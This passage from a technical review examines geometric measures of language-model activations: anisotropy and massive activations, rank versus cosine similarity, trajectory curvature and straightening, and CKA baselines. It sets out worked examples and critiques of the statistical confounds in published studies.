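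The origin of these coordinates is less clear. Luo and colleagues attributed them to positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, because the outliers disappeared when the team trained RoBERTa without those embeddings. But that version could not use word order and predicted text far worse (a perplexity of 354 against 4.3), so removing the embeddings changed much more than the outliers. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, found no major outliers in multilingual BERT, which also has positional embeddings, so these embeddings are not enough to produce outliers. The model's mean cosine is still 0.24 to 0.27 in six languages, and no coordinate contributes more than about 4 per cent of that, which shows that anisotropy can come from an offset spread over many coordinates.

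### Massive activations

Later language models have much larger outliers, but only on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entries at one layer were 2,622 and 1,547, compared with a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

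Two tokens with massive activations have a cosine similarity close to 1. If both have entries of 2,500 and −1,500 in the same two coordinates, and their remaining coordinates are unrelated and have norm 30 in each vector, their cosine similarity is 0.9999. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that such tokens point in nearly the same direction once the large values appear.

Averaging over tokens spreads the effect to whole texts. In a text of 100 tokens, one token with the entries above adds an offset of norm 29 to the average. If the other tokens contribute a remainder of norm 10 that is unrelated from text to text, any two such texts have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Leaving out the first token helps, but not if a full stop or line break later in the text also has massive activations.

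Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found massive activations in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They traced these activations to one feed-forward layer, the part of a block that processes each token separately. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a large value in coordinate 894 of this layer's input triggers them. Random input vectors produced massive activations when their largest entry was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates. Massive activations also appeared on the first token of a random sequence, so they do not depend on a text's meaning.

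Models can nevertheless depend on these values. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their mean over many texts changed almost nothing. The model apparently uses them as constants, so an analyst can subtract or drop them from a copy of the vectors without losing much information about the input. Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that zeroing the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. They intervened in the last four layers, whereas Sun and colleagues intervened at the layer where the values first appear.

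### When rank measures beat cosine

A rank measure replaces each entry with its rank within its vector, from smallest to largest, then correlates the two lists of ranks. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996 but a rank correlation of 0.2. The large entry counts only as the highest rank, and a single rank has much less influence among 768 entries than among four.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders (models that turn a text into one vector) and seven datasets of sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the correct labels, and called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance.

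| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | Crowded |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | Crowded |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | Crowded |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.5% | Well spread |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | Well spread |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | Well spread |

On the nine crowded encoders, the rank measure scored 0.053 higher than cosine on average, up from a low 0.324. On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001. The variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain with a linear correlation of 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2), compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine of random pairs. E5-large, for example, has a high mean cosine for random pairs, but the offset is nearly the same for all cosines, so it barely changes their order.

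Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. On crowded encoders, cosine's score rose to 0.417 and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they hold. Even the improved score is well below the well-spread encoders' average of 0.602, so changing the measure does not make a general language model a good encoder.

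### Models that leave the scaling free

In some models, the scale of a coordinate is arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by ten leaves the predictions unchanged.

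For example, a user (2, 3) has dot products of 5 and −1 with the items (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the user's second coordinate by 10 and dividing the items' second coordinates by 10 gives the user (2, 30) and the items (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The dot products are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate in the same way instead makes it −0.98.

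Whether training settles the scale depends on the penalty that keeps the learned values small. With the data in a matrix X and the learned matrices A and B, one common objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the product ABᵀ matters here, so for any invertible diagonal matrix D, the pair AD and BD⁻¹ does exactly as well as A and B. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes every item orthogonal to every other. If the penalty is λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) instead, rescaling changes its size and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

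They expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) stretched a hidden layer in two small image classifiers and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but cosine similarities changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, an input kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

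This experiment shows that equivalent networks can have different cosines, but it doesn't show that the one training produces is arbitrary. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises each weight matrix separately, much like the penalty that makes the cosines unique. Cain did not test transformers, whose residual stream is also harder to rescale because each block normalises it first. Stretching one coordinate changes the norm by a different factor for each input, and fixed weights cannot undo that. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve the norm, but they also leave cosines unchanged. The "value" vectors inside an attention head are easier to rescale. The head averages them and multiplies the result by a matrix, so changing that matrix can cancel any stretch.

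*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* replies to Steck and colleagues that the freedom to rescale coordinates disappears if the vectors are kept at norm 1 during training, as they are for many sentence encoders. Normalising after training does not help, since the items (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 both before and after. The paper accepts that the problem remains for deep networks trained without this constraint.

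### What each remedy repairs and removes

Standardising a coordinate means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Removing top components means centring the data and then deleting the directions of greatest variance.

| Remedy | Repairs | Does not repair | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | A shared offset | Coordinates with very large variance | Whatever all the inputs have in common, such as their language |
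| Standardising coordinates | A shared offset and oversized coordinates | Dominant directions spread over many coordinates | Real differences in how strongly coordinates respond |
| Removing top components | A shared offset and dominant directions of any orientation | Dominant directions beyond the number removed | The main contrast in the data |
| Comparing ranks | The influence of a few extreme entries | An offset that fixes the order of the entries | The size of the differences between entries |

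Timkey and van Schijndel tested all four against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked most consistently, improving every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance as well as large means. Removing seven components failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Using ranks helped in every layer, but often less than standardising. After standardising, the last layers of these models matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The apparent loss of information about word meaning that earlier studies had found in the last layers therefore came from the similarity measure.

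Standardising can amplify noise when a coordinate hardly varies. If the coordinate's only variation is noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, standardising multiplies that noise by 100 and gives it the same weight as any informative coordinate. Whitening can magnify noise in the same way.

Rank correlation can fail completely when vectors share an offset. If every vector is (10, 20, 30, 40) plus noise of about 1 per entry, the order of the entries never changes and every pair has a rank correlation of 1. A rank measure therefore needs its own baseline from random pairs, and the vectors may need to be centred first.

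Removing top components is the riskiest of the four, because a high-variance direction may be either a nuisance or the main finding. On the well-spread encoders in Parupudi's study, removing ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014. Rajaee and Pilehvar grouped multilingual BERT's vectors into clusters and removed each cluster's dominant directions. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings of English sentence pairs from 0.61 to 0.72, which is an improvement for a study of meaning. It also weakened a visible grouping of words by frequency, so the same step would harm a study of word frequency.

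Keeping only the top components can be just as misleading. In Qwen3-8B, two components account for 98 per cent of the variance at the layer where languages seem to overlap most, but Holmström and colleagues found that the information identifying a sentence's language lies largely outside the dominant directions. Analysing only those two components would make the languages look more alike than they are.

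## Measuring how a trajectory bends

Cosine similarity compares two activation vectors, but the shape of a trajectory involves at least three, in order. Researchers summarise that shape with an angle, a curvature or a ratio of distances. All of these measures have definite values for random data, and some change with the scale of the vectors or the length of the path.

### Turning angle, Menger curvature and directness

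Let x, y and z be three successive points, joined by the steps u = y − x and v = z − y. The turning angle at y is the angle between the two steps:

θ = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

It is 0 degrees when the path goes straight on and 180 degrees when it doubles back. Menger curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through the three points. If A is the area of the triangle they form, then

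1/R = 4A / (‖u‖‖v‖‖z − x‖) = 2 sin θ / ‖z − x‖.

Directness describes a whole trajectory y₀, y₁, …, y_N. It divides the distance from start to end by the length of the path:

D = ‖y_N − y₀‖ / (‖y₁ − y₀‖ + … + ‖y_N − y_{N−1}‖).

The points (3, 4), (6, 8) and (12, 9) from the earlier sections have a turning angle of 44 degrees, a Menger curvature of 0.134 (a circle of radius 7.5) and a directness of 10.3/11.1 = 0.93.

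Multiplying every point by c multiplies every distance by c. The turning angle and the directness stay the same, but the Menger curvature is divided by c. Multiplying the three points by ten gives a curvature of 0.0134 for a path of the same shape.

Turning angle and Menger curvature can also give very different results when a path reverses. A path that runs along a line from 0 to 10 and back to 4 has a turning angle of 180 degrees, but its Menger curvature is 0 because the three points lie on a line.

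The word "curvature" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) follows a model's activation vector from one turn of a conversation to the next and defines "temporal curvature" as the cosine of the turning angle, so a higher value means a straighter path. Xu (2025) describes the measure in an earlier study as the angle between adjacent activation vectors, but that study measured the angle between adjacent steps, which are the differences between consecutive vectors. These angles can differ. For example, the angle between the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 0 degrees, but a path through them can turn by 44 degrees at the second, depending on the next vector.

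### The values that random data produce

In a random walk, each step is independent of the one before. Independent directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so the turning angle is about 90 degrees.

Successive steps between independent points are correlated because they share a point. For points x, y and z, the steps are u = y − x and v = z − y, so a random displacement of y is added to u and subtracted from v. If the points have mean zero and norm r, their dot products with one another are near zero, so u · v ≈ −‖y‖² = −r², while each step has a squared norm of about 2r². The cosine of the turning angle is therefore about −1/2, which makes the angle about 120 degrees. Geometrically, the three points form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the path turns at y by 180 degrees minus the inner angle of about 60.

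| Path | Turning angle | Menger curvature | Directness after N steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° | 0 | 1 |
| Random walk with steps of length s | 90° | 1.41/s | 1/√N |
| Independent points of norm r | 120° | 1.22/r | 1/N |

At d = 4,096, single turning angles vary by less than a degree (one standard deviation) around the two random baselines. The mean of 120 degrees for independent points holds even in two dimensions. The inner angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and each point is equally likely to be the middle one, so the inner angle at the middle point averages 60 degrees and the turning angle averages 120. For the same reason, shuffling the order of a trajectory's recorded vectors gives an average turning angle of 120 degrees whatever the vectors are. A real trajectory with a lower average than its shuffled version has some order, but a random walk also has a lower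 average than its shuffled version.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) follows each token from layer to layer and measures the angle between successive steps. It takes 90 degrees as the random reference and treats angles above 100 degrees as strong reorientations. The 90-degree reference assumes a random walk, which is reasonable here because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. But unrelated points give 120 degrees, so an angle above 100 degrees may only mean that the token's vectors at successive layers are weakly related.

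A turning angle of 90 degrees can come from a noisy straight path as well as from a random walk. Suppose a trajectory moves in a straight line with steps of length a, and each point also carries independent noise of norm b. The cosine between successive steps is then (a² − b²)/(a² + 2b²), so the turning angle is 90 degrees when a = b. In that case, recording only every tenth point makes the true steps ten times longer but leaves the noise unchanged, which reduces the turning angle to 14 degrees. Turning angles from studies that sample at different intervals are therefore not comparable.

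### What normalising the points does to curvature

L2 normalisation moves every point onto the unit sphere, where no three distinct points lie on a straight line. The points (10, 0), (10, 10) and (10, 20) lie on a line, so their turning angle and Menger curvature are both 0. Normalising gives (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.89), which lie on a circle of radius 1, so their Menger curvature is exactly 1. Their turning angle is about 32 degrees.

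After L2 normalisation, the Menger curvature of any three distinct points is at least 1, because the circle through them lies on the unit sphere and so has a radius of at most 1. Three independent random directions form an equilateral triangle with sides of √2, whose circle has a radius of √2/√3, or about 0.82, so their Menger curvature is about 1.22. A value of 1.1 is therefore close to the minimum and is not evidence of a sharply curved path.

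When a straight path leads directly away from the origin, normalising turns all its points, such as (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), into the same point, so the turning angle is undefined. With a little noise in the data, the angle depends only on the noise.

Raw Menger curvature is hard to compare across layers because norms grow with depth. For independent vectors, it is 0.122 at an early layer where the norm is 10 and 0.0122 at a late layer where the norm is 100. The path appears ten times straighter at the late layer, even though it is noise at both layers and its turning angle stays at 120 degrees. Normalising the points fixes this problem, giving a curvature of 1.22 at both layers.

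Normalising vectors to unit length does not make anisotropic layers comparable. If unrelated vectors have a mean cosine of c, they lie √(2(1 − c)) apart after normalisation, and the Menger curvature of any three of them is √(1.5/(1 − c)). Schulte and Rügamer measured mean cosines of about 0.2 in Llama and about 0.8 in Pythia, so unrelated prompts would give curvatures of 1.4 and 2.7. A researcher comparing the two models could then conclude that Pythia's trajectories bend twice as much, when its vectors merely lie closer together.

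Multiplying the Menger curvature of the raw points by the mean step length gives a measure that does not depend on scale or on a shared offset. In any layer, it is about 1.41 for a random walk and 1.73 for independent points.

### Which studies normalise

Most of the studies in this section compute curvature from raw points. Zhou and colleagues and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* use Menger curvature, and neither describes normalising the points. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) uses turning angles between raw vectors.

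*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both turning angles and a Menger curvature computed after rescaling each step, rather than each point, to length 1. Two successive steps then form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third of length 2 cos(θ/2), where θ is the turning angle, so the Menger curvature is 2 sin(θ/2). Because this depends only on θ, the agreement the paper reports between the two measures is not separate confirmation.

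*Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (Tian, Liu and Wang, 2026) does normalise the points. It uses curvature to decide where to divide a long text into segments, so that a model can store the less important ones in compressed form. Its measure of curvature is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two displacements, one from the average of the latest few vectors to the current vector, and the other from the current vector to the average of the next few. This averaging shifts the baseline again, to about 152 degrees for independent points with windows of eight tokens. The shift does little harm here, because the method only needs to find where curvature is high relative to the rest of the same text, but the values cannot be compared with ordinary turning angles.

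| Study | Measure called curvature | Straight line | Random walk | Independent points | Effect of multiplying all points by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Turning angle | 0° | 90° | 120° | None |
| *Geometry of Divergence* | Cosine of the turning angle | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Menger curvature of raw points | 0 | 1.41/s | 1.22/r | Ten times smaller |
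| Hosseini and colleagues | Menger curvature after rescaling each step | 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | None |

### Logic as a flow through representation space

Zhou and colleagues chose Menger curvature because it combines the angle of a turn with the distances around it, which they consider an advantage over cosine similarity. Anything that affects these distances can therefore also affect their results.

They used GPT-5 to write 30 abstract logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps each, then to rewrite every argument for 20 topics, such as weather and finance, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This produced 2,430 texts. They represented each step as one point, the average of the final-layer vectors of its tokens.

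They then compared pairs of texts in three ways. Position similarity is the mean cosine between matching points on the two trajectories, and velocity similarity is the mean cosine between matching steps. Curvature similarity is the correlation between the two series of Menger curvatures. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of the arguments and ran the shuffled texts through Qwen3 0.6B.

| Measure | Model | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
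|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Position | LLaMA3 8B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Position | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Velocity | LLaMA3 8B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Velocity | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature | LLaMA3 8B | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
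| Curvature | Qwen3 0.6B, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In all six models, texts in the same language have the most similar positions, while texts with the same logic have the most similar velocities and curvatures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the direction and bending of the flow, regardless of topic or language.

Sentence length alone could produce much of the curvature result. If every token's vector were pure noise of norm 10, the average over a sentence of 25 tokens would have norm 2, and the average over a sentence of 4 tokens would have norm 5. Three long sentences in a row would then have a Menger curvature of 1.22/2 = 0.61, and three short ones 1.22/5 = 0.24. These values barely vary in high dimensions, so two texts with the same sequence of long and short sentences would have almost perfectly correlated curvatures. Versions of the same argument are likely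 to share such a sequence, because a rule ("If the firm's interest coverage ratio exceeds 3.0x, then …") takes more words than a fact ("Bond A is a U.S. Treasury") in any language.

Length cannot explain the velocity result, since the steps of two independent noise trajectories have a cosine near 0. Shared wording might explain it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the sixth step of the English weather text begins "From [1] and [5]", the finance text has the same phrase in brackets at the end, and the German versions have "aus [1] und [5]". The numbers are the same across topics and languages but differ between arguments with different logic.

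Shuffling each text separately removes the logic, but it also breaks the match in sentence length and wording between versions of an argument. A better control would apply the same random order to every version. Lengths and wording would still match, and any remaining similarity could not come from valid reasoning. Regressing the curvatures on sentence length and correlating the residuals would test whether length explains the similarity.

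The claim that the flow is smooth has weaker support. Zhou and colleagues prove that a smooth curve can pass through the recorded points, but this is true of any finite set of distinct points, including random ones. They acknowledge that no experiment can strictly verify smoothness, because language comes in discrete units. As evidence, they show that the norms of successive steps do not jump abruptly in six answers to one mathematics problem. Independent random points would also pass this check, since the distances between them are nearly equal.

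### Longer paths are less direct

The mean turning angle of a random walk is 90 degrees at any length, but the walk's directness (the distance between its ends divided by the distance travelled) falls as it gets longer. After N orthogonal steps of length s, the squared distance from the start is Ns², so directness is √N × s divided by N × s, or 1/√N. This is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. For independent points, the first and last are no further apart than consecutive points, so directness is 1/N, or 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 400.

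Biologists who track animals have long known that longer paths look less direct. The same effect is a serious problem for studies of reasoning, because language models tend to write more when a problem is harder. A researcher who correlates difficulty with directness will find that harder problems produce more winding trajectories, even if the model's vectors follow a random walk on every problem.

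*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* measured this confound in six matched pairs of models. Each pair sets a model with reasoning training against an ordinary instruction-tuned counterpart:

| Reasoning model | Baseline |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
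| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Phi-4 |

The models attempted 500 problems in each of three domains: competitive programming (Codeforces), mathematics (MATH) and logical satisfiability (SAT). The study estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. In each of five runs per problem, it recorded the residual stream at five layers on every tenth token until the final answer began.

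To correct for length, the study regressed directness on log N, where N is the number of tokens, separately for each model and layer. It then correlated difficulty with the part of directness that the regression did not predict. On programming problems, the median correlation for reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it, so at a given length, harder problems tended to have more direct trajectories.

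| Domain | Group | All answers | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Programming | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | Baseline | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Satisfiability | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability | Baseline | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

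The reasoning models differ clearly from their baselines only in programming. In satisfiability, both groups show the positive relation. In mathematics, the relation becomes only slightly positive for reasoning models, while the baselines' median stays negative.

The result for directness also depends on the method used to correct for length. The study compared how log N and three alternative corrections ranked the models. A regression on 1/√N, the form that a random walk follows, gave nearly the same ranking as log N (a rank correlation of 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave an unrelated ranking (−0.003), and comparing only outputs of similar length gave a partly reversed one (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied, so the existence of the gap is better supported than any particular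 value for it.

A second measure, the standard deviation of Menger curvature along the path, also separated reasoning models from baselines on programming. Its median correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and −0.02 for baselines, meaning that reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems. The ranking of models varied less across corrections on this measure than on directness. But the evidence for more even bending is weaker than it appears from the −0.52 correlation, because the median for reasoning models shrank from about −0.5 with the log N correction to −0.02 when the study compared outputs of similar length, and some dependence on length remained after the log N correction.

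Other checks make an accidental pattern unlikely. Shuffling the difficulty scores among problems rarely produced correlations as large as the real ones on programming. The relation was already present in the first tenth of the reasoning models' programming solutions. Its cause is unknown. Removing all the information about difficulty that a linear classifier could use from the vectors of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left the correlation unchanged at 0.483, and pushing the model's activations along the difficulty direction had no consistent effect.

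### Do language models straighten their trajectories?

The best-known finding about turning angles concerns the path from word to word within a single layer. *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) found that turning angles are near chance in the early layers of language models and smallest in the middle layers, especially for predictable sentences. The paper calls the drop from the first layer "straightening". The idea comes from vision research, where a straight path would let the brain predict what comes next by continuing the line. A language model might predict the next word in the same way.

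Averaging over context can also straighten a path, even when the network predicts nothing. Suppose the input vectors are independent, with a turning angle of 120 degrees. If a layer replaces each vector with the average of the latest four, the angle falls to 90 degrees. If the next layer does the same, it falls to 51 degrees, although the data are still noise. Attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, so a test for straightening needs a control that passes through the same network.

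Hosseini and colleagues ran such a control on Gemma 2 27B, measuring straightening for 600 passages of narrative text and for the same passages with their tokens shuffled. The natural text straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and the shuffled text straightened much less. A fixed averaging step in the architecture would have affected both, so it cannot explain the difference. But the model may combine context more when the text makes sense, and the control does not distinguish that from preparing to continue a line.

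As a second control, King and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B through training. In the untrained model, turning angles were high in every layer, about as high as for the embeddings. The dip in the middle layers developed only during training, so the model must learn to straighten its paths.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether straightening increases as a model learns from its prompt. They placed 36 words on a hidden six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, the model scored valid next words higher, and its trajectories on new five-word walks were straighter, than with a short context. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with these scores. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only five averages and both quantities rise with context length. A long context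 of shuffled words would show how much of the straightening comes from length alone.

A harder version used a hidden grid of 16 places, each shown as one of four related words. The researchers left some word pairs out of the context and tested the model on them. The model still favoured these pairs, and the paths were again straighter with a long context than with a short one, so memorised word pairs cannot explain the effect.

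Straightening did not accompany every kind of learning. When the prompt gave examples of countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting before each answer became steadily straighter, but the path through the answers did not change. In riddles, the path through the answer was less straight with eight worked examples than with none. Straighter paths therefore seem to indicate text that continues a familiar pattern, and they are a poor guide to whether a model has learned a task.

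King and colleagues tested the link to prediction more directly in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They compared the average of the three latest turning angles with the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Sharper bends went with greater uncertainty, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, or roughly 2 per cent of the variance. The controls, vector norms and step lengths, were either more weakly linked to entropy in the middle layers or linked to it only in later layers. The team also tested whether curvature improved predictions based on a token's overall frequency.

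They next shifted single activation vectors by a fifth of the length of the following step and measured the effect on entropy. Shifts in random directions, or along the main directions of variance in the data, showed no reliable relation between curvature and entropy. Shifts within the plane of the two latest steps showed the clearest relation, even after the team matched the kinds of shift for their effect on curvature. This is causal evidence that the plane matters to the prediction, but it does not isolate bending, because moving a vector within that plane also moves it towards or away from the preceding tokens' vectors.

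In a final experiment, King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on turning angles in two middle layers. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty slightly reduced uncertainty on all three test datasets, and rewarding sharper turns increased it on two. All the models predicted held-out text about equally well. The comparison used only sentences on which both interventions had changed the turning angles as intended, so the average effect over all sentences could be smaller.

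Straightening also varies within a text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) reports straighter trajectories at the ends of sentences, followed by larger changes in the activation vectors. Measures of processing difficulty, such as the number of grammatical relations still open, did not fully explain the pattern. Massive activations often occur on full stops, so such comparisons should analyse punctuation separately.

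In *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of people listening to speech and found that trajectories were most curved in lower auditory areas and progressively straighter higher in the processing hierarchy. Their method relies on a link between the timescale on which individual units respond and the curvature of the whole population's trajectory. A unit that responds slowly averages its input over a longer period, which would straighten the trajectory even if the input were random. A null that smooths random vectors to the same timescale would show how much straightening to expect from slow responses alone. The same test would suit language models, with the smoothing matched to how far back each layer's attention reaches.

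## Comparing two networks with a similarity score

Cosine similarity and curvature describe the vectors of one network. They cannot compare two networks directly, because the networks' vectors may have different numbers of entries, and coordinate 5 in one need not correspond to coordinate 5 in the other. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both networks and score how similarly the resulting vectors are arranged. Some of these scores are far above zero even for unrelated networks.

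### Three similarity scores

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Let K be the table of dot products between the centred activation vectors of every pair of inputs in one network, and let L be the same table for the other network. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long vector:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖‖L‖).

It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating all of a network's vectors or multiplying them by the same number leaves it unchanged.

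Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and averages the fraction that the two networks share.

Suppose one network gives three inputs the vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (12, 9) from the earlier sections, and another gives them the single numbers 1, 2 and 6. The three distances between inputs have the same order in both networks, so RSA is 1. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for k = 1 is also 1, but CKA is 0.93.

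These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a random pairing of the three inputs would score 0.53 on average. The inputs can be paired in only six ways, and reordering the second network's numbers to produce each pairing gives CKAs of 0.93, 0.85, 0.66, 0.53, 0.11 and 0.07.

### Why unrelated networks can have a high CKA

A larger sample does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose two networks of width d map n inputs to independent vectors with independent standard normal coordinates. The diagonal entries of K and L are squared norms of about d, so their products contribute about nd² to the numerator of CKA. The off-diagonal entries are dot products between the vectors for different inputs. Their products are as likely to be positive as negative, so they contribute about 0.

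The denominator squares the off-diagonal entries, so they no longer cancel. Each has variance d, and there are about n² of them, so the squared norm of each table is nd² + n²d = nd(n + d). Dividing nd² by nd(n + d) gives d/(n + d).

Two independent Gaussian representations of n inputs, each with width d, have an expected linear CKA of about d/(n + d). For n = 1,024, this is 0.43 at d = 768 and 0.80 at d = 4,096. Lowering this expected value to 0.05 at d = 4,096 would require about 78,000 inputs. The value is high because both representations place the inputs at the corners of a nearly regular simplex.

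Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this effect the width confounder and prove that it also inflates the score of networks that do share a signal. If the CKA would be c with unlimited data, the expected score in the Gaussian case is (nc + d)/(n + d) for n inputs and width d. With 1,024 inputs and a true similarity of c = 0.25, the expected score is 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

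Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, which does not depend on width. If the networks are unrelated, a point's neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being its neighbour in the other. RSA has a baseline near zero because a correlation subtracts each list's average distance before comparing the lists.

Debiased CKA removes the bias by leaving out the diagonal entries and adjusting for centring. Its expected value under random pairing is exactly 0, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

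| Score for unrelated Gaussian networks, n = 1,024 | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 |
| RSA | About 0 | About 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Real activations usually inflate CKA less than this table suggests, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact mean CKA over random pairings as √(PR₁PR₂)/(n − 1), where PR, the participation ratio of each network's data, measures how many directions share the variance. For many inputs, this mean is close to D/(n + D) if both networks have effective dimension D. The effective dimension is the square of the summed variances along all directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. A layer with 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of 0.05 instead of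 0.80. In the Qwen model with 59 per cent of its variance in one coordinate, the effective dimension is below 3 and the baseline is below 0.003.

A low baseline also has a drawback, because the score then depends on only a few directions. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports that removing the leading principal component from a representation lowered its CKA with the original to 0.27. A high CKA between two networks may therefore mean only that they share one or two main contrasts.

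### Searching for the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so many studies compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently and normally around the same mean, the highest of 576 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above it, compared with 2.6 for two networks with 12 layers each. Gröger and colleagues call this increase with depth the depth confounder.

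This matters less with more inputs. The standard deviation of debiased CKA under random pairing is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.029 for 50 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024. The best of 576 unrelated pairs would score about 0.09 with 50 inputs and 0.004 with 1,024.

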